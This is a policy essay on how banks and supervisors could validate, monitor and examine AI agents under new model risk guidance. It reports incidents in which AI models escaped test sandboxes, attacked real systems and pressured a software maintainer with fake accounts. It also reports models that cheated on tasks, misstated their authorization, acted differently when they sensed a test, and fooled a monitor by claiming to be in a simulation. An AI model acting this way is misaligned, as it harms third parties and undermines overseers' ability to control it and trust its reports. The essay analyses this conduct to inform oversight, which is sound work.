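In the third footnote of SR 26-2, attached to the definition of a model, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and conclude that they are "not within the scope of this guidance". They do not define generative or agentic AI. A bank that uses a language model to read loan applications and an older statistical model to score them would have to decide for itself which parts of the process the guidance covers.

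Regulators say they left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology is novel. They do not argue that an agent has too many purposes to validate, or that nobody can explain its decisions. Since a technology eventually stops being novel, the wording leaves room to include agents later, but regulators do not indicate what would have to change first.

The footnote in SR 26-2 still says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. This is weaker than the equivalent footnote in SR 11-7, from 2011, which said that banks should subject methods outside its definition of a model to "a rigorous control process". SR 26-2 lets each bank decide how rigorous to be. Supervisors keep their general power to act against unsafe or unsound practices, whatever technology is involved.

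Much of what agents do may never have been in scope. Both documents define a model by its quantitative estimates, and an agent that writes to a customer or closes an alert does not produce an estimate of that kind. Banks do not rely on the probabilities a language model calculates for each word it writes, though someone could argue that these count as estimates. An agent that gave every customer a risk score from 0 to 100 would have fit the 2011 definition much more easily. The footnote therefore changed more for agents that score or forecast than for agents that write and act.

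That gap in the definition is older than the footnote and harder to fix. Validators can back-test a forecast of 200 defaults by comparing it with the actual count of, say, 350. They have no similar count for a decision to email a customer, so they would need some other standard for a good decision, which removing the footnote would not provide.

### A retreat or an admission

Critics can read the exclusion as a retreat by the agencies at a time when banks are quickly adopting agents and want guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about agentic AI by themselves. It cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so the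 starting number must have been small, which makes the percentage less alarming.

State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI endangers the financial system, according to American Banker's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her party objected to those policies in general and did not name SR 26-2, but that guidance's clause on non-compliance also tends to limit criticism of banks.

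The exclusion can also be read as an admission that a fixed framework would not fit. People familiar with the regulators' thinking told Reuters that AI is advancing much faster than agencies can learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date (The Standard, June 2026). Poorly fitting guidance can do harm. For example, if banks had to write an annual validation report on an agent whose underlying model changed every two months, they might spend their effort documenting a version they no longer used. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* accepts that AI has advanced faster than traditional governance, but insists that banks must still confront the risks.

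The novelty of agents better explains why a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes them, but a retreat from strict supervision better explains the rest of the guidance. Novelty is a plausible reason to leave agents out of a document about quantitative estimates. It doesn't explain why the agencies also relaxed their approach to credit models that banks have used for decades, or why they asked for no controls on agents when they could have asked for a few basic ones, such as an inventory of agents and a named person responsible for each.

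The OCC (2026) wrote in the bulletin accompanying the guidance that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026, so its questions are unknown. The request would impose no duties, but it would give banks, developers and critics a formal chance to say which parts of validation could work for agents.

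Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, seemed to leave the matter open in a May speech. She noted that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks for AI, then said that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, before the three agencies had asked their questions, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The title refers to ordinary AI, following a recent executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

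The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the principles of the April guidance, SR 26-2, apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is mainly useful for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC used AI to help prepare it, had a person review and approve the text, and expects to update it regularly.

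The framework ranks risk differently from SR 26-2, the April guidance, under which a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. The OCC now suggests that banks may classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much authority they have given the AI and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This approach suits general-purpose agents better, because a bank can list an agent's permissions.

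The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives more detail on what examiners may look for. Before a bank puts an agent to work, it may document:

- what the agent is for, and what it is not for
- who or what can start it
- which data and systems it can reach
- what actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

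For an agent that investigates money laundering, such a document might allow it to read payment records and draft a report, forbid it to contact customers, and require a person to approve any decision to freeze an account. Examiners can then test the agent against its stated purpose.

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches the agent work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice may depend on how serious and reversible the agent's actions are, how independently it works and how many cases it handles. The number of cases matters because, at 300 alerts an hour, a person on the loop would have twelve seconds for each.

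Some principles of model risk management may still help, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, but banks may have to adapt how often and how independently they check an agent. An agent can give different answers to the same question, and a vendor may continually update the model behind it. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious damage. An agent that handles 99.9% of cases correctly could still cause a scandal if the remaining 0.1% included a leak of customer files. The framework does not try to answer the harder question of whether validators can carry out all three parts of validation on such an agent.

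The OCC's framework has even less formal force than SR 26-2. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and should tailor their work to how much each use matters. Morrison Foerster still advises banks that the document shows what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for questions based on it anyway, because the examiners who ask them also grade the bank.

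State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have produced something similar. In September their umbrella group published an AI playbook for examiners, with questions, lists of documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of those banks are well below the $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may reach banks for which SR 26-2 has little relevance. Patrick Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely.

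### What examiners ask and how banks respond

One of the people who spoke to Reuters said AI was coming up in every bank examination by June 2026. According to the article in The Standard, OCC and Fed examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They asked what stops a system from accessing or inferring data beyond its authorized limits, whether a "kill switch" could shut the system down, and who had the authority to use the switch. They also asked how a bank makes sure that its vendors and their subcontractors meet its own standards, and how it would leave a vendor that had a safety breach.

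These questions are about access, authority and fallbacks, which a bank can document and an examiner can check. Hardly any require the examiner to understand how a model reasons. For example, an examiner can ask staff to shut down an agent during a visit and time how long it takes. For now the agencies are gathering information rather than restricting particular uses, so a poor answer may have few consequences unless it reveals an unsafe practice or a breach of existing law.

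The questions had become more pointed by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defense and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank put more weight on recovery. They were pressing banks to improve their plans for resuming work after a disruption, because the two central banks feared that AI could cause serious harm in financial markets sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. The sources are unnamed, and neither the questions nor the banks' answers are public.

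Some banks have tightened their controls without waiting for guidance. Earlier in 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at several organizations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several American banks then set up teams to examine their own agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The banks are cutting agents off from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials and separating test environments from daily operations. One person said banks also limit how long an agent can keep working, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and prepare backup plans in case they have to shut it down.

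Those measures are not validation in the sense of SR 11-7, because they would look the same whether the agent's judgment was good or bad. SR 11-7 recommended similar steps, such as restricting the model's use and adding other controls, when validators lacked the data to do their work. Those steps were meant for exceptional cases in 2011, but they are becoming normal practice for AI agents.

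## Validating an agent with no single purpose

Bank-style validation works poorly on a general-purpose AI model. It can work on an agent with one fixed job if software outside the model enforces the job's limits. A bank might run a credit-scoring model that estimates each borrower's chance of default within a year. It might also run the imagined anti-money-laundering agent, which investigates alerts and also has an email account, a place to run code and a company card. SR 26-2 does not cover the agent, but a bank can still put it through the same three parts of validation.

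### Conceptual soundness

A validator of the credit model can ask its developers to justify each variable. Even if the model uses complicated machine learning, it takes a few dozen inputs, and the validator can vary them one at a time and see how the score changes.

Nobody chose the agent's variables. Its input is whatever text it reads, and its behavior depends on billions of weights learned in training. A validator can examine the parts people wrote, such as the agent's instructions and list of tools, but the underlying model has no comparable design to examine.

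Interpretability research tries to fill that gap by examining the numbers a model computes internally. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers Claude models that had attacked real companies' systems during tests. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. The internal readings "weakly suggested" that some of these statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or inconsistent with it. Such a hint is useful to an investigator, but a validator could not approve or reject an agent based on it.

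Anthropic also uses such readings in routine audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. The readings connected that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The tools can show that a consideration played a part in a decision, but they have not shown what the model would have decided without it.

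Replaying a decision with altered evidence gives clearer answers, and it resembles what validators do with a credit model. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model's behavior in the replays depended on whether it had permission and hardly at all on whether the target was real. With the transcript unaltered, it acted against the company's website in about 69% of runs. The rate was 67% when researchers inserted a record showing that the business was years old, 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and zero with an explicit note from the operator.

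That finding would be useful to a validator, but it covers only one kind of decision in one transcript. A credit model with thirty inputs needs thirty such experiments, plus some on combinations of inputs. A validator can't plan a full set for an agent, because nobody can list everything it might read.

Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to enter the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same problem in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it.

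A bank that rents a model through a vendor such as FIS cannot take internal readings. Outside experts may not get them either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### Outcomes analysis without a single outcome

A year after the credit model scores a borrower, the bank can see whether the borrower defaulted. The agent's work rarely has such a clear outcome. If the agent closes a money-laundering alert, the bank may never learn whether the alert was correct, because successful laundering goes undetected. The agent's other tasks need their own standards, most of which depend on someone's judgment.

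The bank can ask experienced investigators to redo a sample of alerts without seeing the agent's answers. This shows how often they disagree with the agent, although some disagreements will be the investigators' mistakes. The bank can also slip in invented cases whose answers it knows.

Researchers who study reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's intent, face the same problem. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detecting it usually takes human inspection or an AI judge, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that software can automatically record whether an agent used one. The count is reliable for those loopholes, but an agent may also cheat in other ways.

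Cheating is harder to count than loan defaults because the result depends heavily on how researchers look for it. In *Every Model Cheats*, written for a security company, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run individually. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of their passes involved it. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. The three figures count different things, so definitions explain part of the gap. NIST, the American standards agency, cautions that its own cheating figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

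### How many runs a rare failure takes

Even a validator who could recognize every failure would find it very hard to rule out rare ones. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A validator who sees none can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

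| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate that 95% confidence cannot exclude | Failures a day at that rate, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that handles a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

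Validators of credit models seldom need such calculations. A bank can lose no more on a bad loan than the amount it lent, so validators care mainly about the average loss, and 10,000 borrowers are plenty to estimate it. The agent, however, could leak the whole customer file in one run.

Checking the results takes more work than running the tests. If a person needs ten minutes to check each run, checking three million runs would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working full-time for a year. An AI judge would be faster, but the result would then put an upper limit only on the rate of failures that the judge can detect.

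The assumption that runs are independent is an even bigger problem. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 25 scenarios, each repeated 120 times, and that any given scenario makes the agent fail either every time or never. The repeats then add no information, so the validator has only 25 observations. The upper limit on the share of new scenarios that would cause a failure is about 11%, more than a hundred times the 0.1% in the table. Real agents are less consistent than this, but a validator still learns much more from a new scenario than from another repeat.

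Anthropic's records contain a failure that was rare overall but common under certain conditions. The company's first review, which Willison (2026) quotes, covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a validator who sampled 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of seeing no break-ins. Yet when Anthropic built a simulation with the critical features of these incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Someone had to think of those conditions, because running more ordinary exercises would have been an inefficient way to find the problem.

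### Models that recognize a test

Validation also assumes that behavior in testing predicts behavior in use. This almost always holds for a credit-scoring model, because the same borrower gets the same score whether a validator or a loan officer runs the model. But a language model can detect signs that it is or may be under test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

AISI tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

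A validator needs what Cheema calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. The 96% shows only that validators cannot assume invariance. It does not by itself make the results wrong, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would otherwise.

A small experiment suggests that at least one recent model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% of runs taking the shortcut without it and 53% with it. peralice calls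 the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. If it held more widely, a validator whose tests were recognizable as tests could underestimate cheating almost fivefold.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make its score meaningless. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described cases in which Opus 4.6 recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. In those cases, a correct answer did not show that the model could find hard-to-locate information.

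Awareness of being tested might also make a model look worse than it would be among real people. In Anthropic's simulation of the break-ins, the model took severely harmful actions only in runs where it had treated the situation as fake in some way. A validator therefore cannot correct for awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because it is unknown whether awareness makes the model look better or worse.

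Validators should not dismiss bad results just because the model may have thought it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI researchers' own simulations of an attack by Mythos 5. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Validators should therefore give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

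### What cheating rates predict

The widest public comparison of cheating by agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to track its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

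On identical tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A validation result therefore applies only to the model tested, and it becomes obsolete if the vendor switches to another model, even one from the same developer.

Results from one set of tasks also do not carry over neatly to another. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. On a benchmark that peralice's group is still building, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both sets of figures may be right for their own tasks, but neither gives the rate for an agent that investigates payments.

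A high score may be a warning sign if the agent cheated to get it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a sign of trouble on high-stakes ones. Anthropic found some evidence for this when it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, then gave it a simplified simulation of the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did.

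Mythos 5, the model that took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in Anthropic's other hacking simulation, was one of those eight. A bank could use cheating scores to rule out the worst models, but a perfect score in one scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another, even when both involve breaking into computers.

### Tests that reached real systems

The break-ins that Anthropic investigated are the most direct evidence on whether a developer's tests reveal how its models will behave. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three in July, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. The four incidents involved seven runs of exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access,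 but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the similar name in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
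- An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It broke into an outside system and stopped when it recognized the mistake.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work, and after that it broke into a third party's machine.

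Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had suggested misbehavior this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic could read the models' reasoning, inspect their internal activity and run as many tests as it liked, which is far more than any bank could do. It still says that reliably finding every failure before deployment is an unsolved problem.

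AISI had a similar incident in July, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI 2026). AISI found no real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar behavior in other companies' models.

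A bank has fair reason not to apply the 82% figure to an agent that reads payment records. The models in Anthropic's incidents had been instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards that ship with public versions, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But Anthropic also built software and data engineering tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it worked. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of those runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Banks often set impossible tasks by accident, for instance when an investigation depends on a document that no longer exists.

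The newer models did improve, and Anthropic has since added these scenarios to its pre-release tests. Adding them helps with known failures, but nobody can say how many other conditions remain untested.

### Monitoring an agent in use

If testing beforehand leaves so much unchecked, ongoing monitoring has to cover more. For the credit model, a monthly report is often enough, because customers and markets change slowly. An agent can cause harm within an afternoon, so monitoring has to happen while the agent is working or soon after.

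Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One monitor, a classifier from its coding product, examines each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones. Another, an offline monitor, is a second AI model that reads the record afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have flagged |
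|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor missed the worst of the three because it read Mythos 5's reasoning and treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A bank that uses one model to check another should therefore have at least one check that sees only what the agent did. At least one other check should include the reasoning, because the research model was caught through its own account.

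Other monitors did better. The classifiers that stop the public from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, and monitors that Anthropic had recently built to detect sandbox escapes reliably caught the behavior. But hacking is a known danger with recognizable signs. Building a monitor for wrongly closed alerts would require knowing what they look like, which is the same problem that made outcomes analysis hard.

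### Validating a bounded deployment

Bankers and researchers suggest validating a single deployment instead of the model itself. A deployment is a particular version of the model with fixed tools, permissions and tasks. In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026), a model-risk executive at Citigroup, argues that validation loses effectiveness when behavior changes between reviews, and wants banks to add continuous monitoring and controls based on use. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects "bounded autonomy" to be the most plausible arrangement in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or under tight constraints.

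The bank would take away the anti-money-laundering agent's access to the email account, the code and the card. The agent could read the records of its current case and draft a recommendation, and a person would decide whether to close the alert or freeze the account. These limits would make each part of validation easier.

**Conceptual soundness** becomes mostly a question of permissions. The validator checks whether the agent has any way to alter a record or send data out of the bank. Ordinary software controls those routes, so people can inspect them and try to get through. This check matters because the exercises in Anthropic's incidents were also meant to be bounded, but a misunderstanding with its partner left internet access available, according to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison. A validator who had tried to open a public web page from inside the exercise would probably have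 found the fault in minutes, without knowing how Claude reasons.

The limits have to be in the software, because written instructions are much weaker. Kouremetis tried increasingly stern warnings against cheating, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models a warning made cheating more common. Instructions are even less reliable against deliberate attackers. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 contest in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models. Only about 3% of the attacks succeeded, but that was more than 62,000. Every agent broke its own rules at least once, and a criminal can keep trying.

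**Outcomes analysis** now mainly checks whether the recommendation was right. Suppose the bank handles 2,000 alerts a day, and investigators redo 3,000 of them and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which now means two bad recommendations a day. The bank can accept such a loose limit on the failure rate because a bad recommendation can do no more than mislead the person who reads it.

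The bank can also run the agent on live alerts alongside its staff for a few months before anyone relies on its answers. The test material then looks the same as the material in real use, so it contains fewer clues that the agent is being tested. This reduces the problem of evaluation awareness but does not remove it.

Some failures involve neither an attacker nor cheating by the agent. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, tested agents on realistic work because sensitive information can leak even when users make harmless requests. An agent that can read every customer's file might put one customer's details into a report on another. Restricting the agent to one case at a time prevents most such leaks and makes the rest easier to find.

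**Ongoing monitoring** also gets easier. When the list of permitted actions is short, a fixed rule can block everything else, whatever the agent's reasoning. Staff can keep redoing a sample of alerts and watch for changes in the share the agent recommends closing.

The agent's judgment is still opaque after all this. If it has a blind spot for one laundering scheme, it may miss that scheme every time, and criminals who notice will use the scheme more. Three thousand ordinary alerts could contain no example of it. The credit model has a similar weakness, since fraudsters learn which applications it approves, but the losses eventually show up in the accounts. Missed laundering may never show up, so the bank needs people to keep inventing test cases that copy new schemes.

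### What undoes a bounded validation

Updates are the most common threat, because a vendor may replace the model behind an agent on its own schedule. The evidence from the old version then counts for much less. If the bank handles 2,000 alerts a day and the model changes every two months, each version processes about 120,000 alerts. Even if investigators checked all of them and found no failures, the bank could not show a failure rate below about one in 40,000 for the version in use. It can ask the vendor to keep a version fixed for longer, but it would then miss improvements. Anthropic reports that attempts to cross a boundary fell from 59% to zero between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so these improvements can be large.

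The number of possible action sequences grows much faster than the number of tools. Over a ten-step task, an agent with three tools can use them in about 59,000 different sequences, and an agent with six tools in about 60 million. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but the validator has to reason about them as a class because nobody can test them all. The kind of tool matters more than the number. Being able to look things up in one more database adds a little to what the agent can do, while being able to run code with an open network connection lets it build tools the validator never saw and leaves the deployment hardly bounded. Under SR 26-2, sound practice when a model is used beyond its original purpose is to consider further analysis and review the controls. For an agent, a change of permissions should trigger the same work even if its official purpose stays the same.

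Agents that interact can get around their limits even if nobody has changed those limits. Suppose the bank's investigating agent cannot send email but can write notes in the case file. A second agent, which handles correspondence, reads the file and writes to customers. Each agent has passed its own validation, but together they can send a customer confidential information about an investigation, which neither could do alone. A customer's reply could also carry hidden instructions back to the investigating agent if the correspondence agent copies them into the file.

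The Federal Reserve's guidance already asks banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including interactions among models and reliance on common data or methods. For agents, that means mapping which agents can read what others write, and validating connected agents as one system. A bank can do this only for agents it owns, not for those that belong to its customers or to other banks. Gong argues that the wider effects of AI in finance depend less on how intelligent the models are than on how institutions connect and govern them. There is little evidence on how connected agents behave. All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent working alone, and the company is only now adapting its tests to settings with several agents.

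Bounding a deployment helps the developer less, because the developer does not control its customers' tools and tasks. It can still block some requests, withhold some models, and search its records for failures that its tests did not predict. Anthropic found the break-ins through such a search, which it carried out after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. By then, some of the break-ins were months old.

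## Examination inside the firm

If Anthropic had been a bank, its supervisors could have searched its records for the break-ins before the company did. Examination suits AI developers better than most bank supervision tools do, because examiners do not need a list of everything a model might do. Its main weakness is that examiners can have the access they need and still overlook the biggest danger, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

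### How examiners work at a large bank

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had roughly 15 to 20 people working permanently on each of the eight largest American banking groups. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) gives a slightly higher figure for the firms the New York Fed supervised most closely that year, with an average team of 12 and about nine specialists in credit, liquidity and other risks working alongside it. The team's head deals with the bank's chief executive and directors. Other members each follow one area, such as the bank's earnings, a line of business or how it pays its managers.

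The team spends most of its time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the bank sends in on its businesses, risks and internal controls. Team members also meet the bank's staff regularly and may ask a manager how she became comfortable with a particular decision. Sometimes they choose one subject, such as loans to property developers, and go through the bank's files on it in depth.

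Supervisors can also ask several banks the same question at once, which they call a horizontal examination. Suppose five banks value a certain kind of loan at 90 cents on the dollar and a sixth values it at 100. The sixth bank may have better loans, but supervisors now know to check how it values them.

Supervisors use the team's findings to rate the bank, usually once a year. A bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs permission to change its directors or senior managers. Supervisors can fine a bank that ignores their notices, order it to stop a practice, and remove its officials.

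*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a critical study by former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, describes how late these intermediate penalties arrived. Under the 1863 law that created national banks, the OCC's main legal power was to close a bank, which was too drastic for a modest breach and would have deprived local businesses of credit. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI supervisor whose only power was to ban a model would be in the position the OCC was in before 1966, and developers might reasonably doubt that it would ever use that power.

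### Checking the bank's own checks

A team of 21 cannot recheck every loan at a bank with millions of customers. As Eisenbach and colleagues describe the Fed's approach, the bank is responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and examiners make sure it has strong processes for doing so. The examiners also form their own view of the bank's capital and liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.

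Examiners have to work inside banks because a bank can follow the rules and still become more dangerous. Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an environmental inspector can measure a factory's smoke. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can count, such as capital, and Tarullo sees the examiner's job as catching whatever makes those limits misleading. His classic example is credit lines, which are promises to lend on request. Early international rules required no capital against a line of up to one year, so banks began to write many lines that lasted just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the New York Fed noticed and reported it.

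AI developers could respond to rules in the same way. If a law required them to test every model before release, a developer could comply in full while its researchers used a stronger, untested model that it never released. An examiner with access to the company's systems would notice this model, which would not appear in the published test results.

### What went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size in a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds backed by the US government. These bonds are very unlikely to default, but their market price falls when interest rates rise, and rates rose rapidly in 2022.

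By the end of that year the bank reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion. The rules for a bank of its size let it leave the difference out of its capital ratio unless it sold the bonds. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold some at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and regulators closed it that morning.

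According to Tarullo, the examiners concentrated almost entirely on how the bank managed its liquidity and paid little attention to how much it had. The high credit quality of its bonds seems to have reassured them. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and its supervisors were slow to respond. A model that Fed staff ran in Washington had also pointed to a possible liquidity problem, but the public record shows no follow-up. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

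More access would not have helped much, since bank analysts knew about the bond losses from published accounts. The examiners needed to compare the bank's procedures with its actual condition. Examiners at an AI developer would make the same mistake if they approved a well-written safety policy, a review board and a long list of tests without asking what the newest model had done that month. If a developer loosened a safety threshold after a model failed to meet it, examiners should treat the change as a warning, because the bank did much the same with its assumptions.

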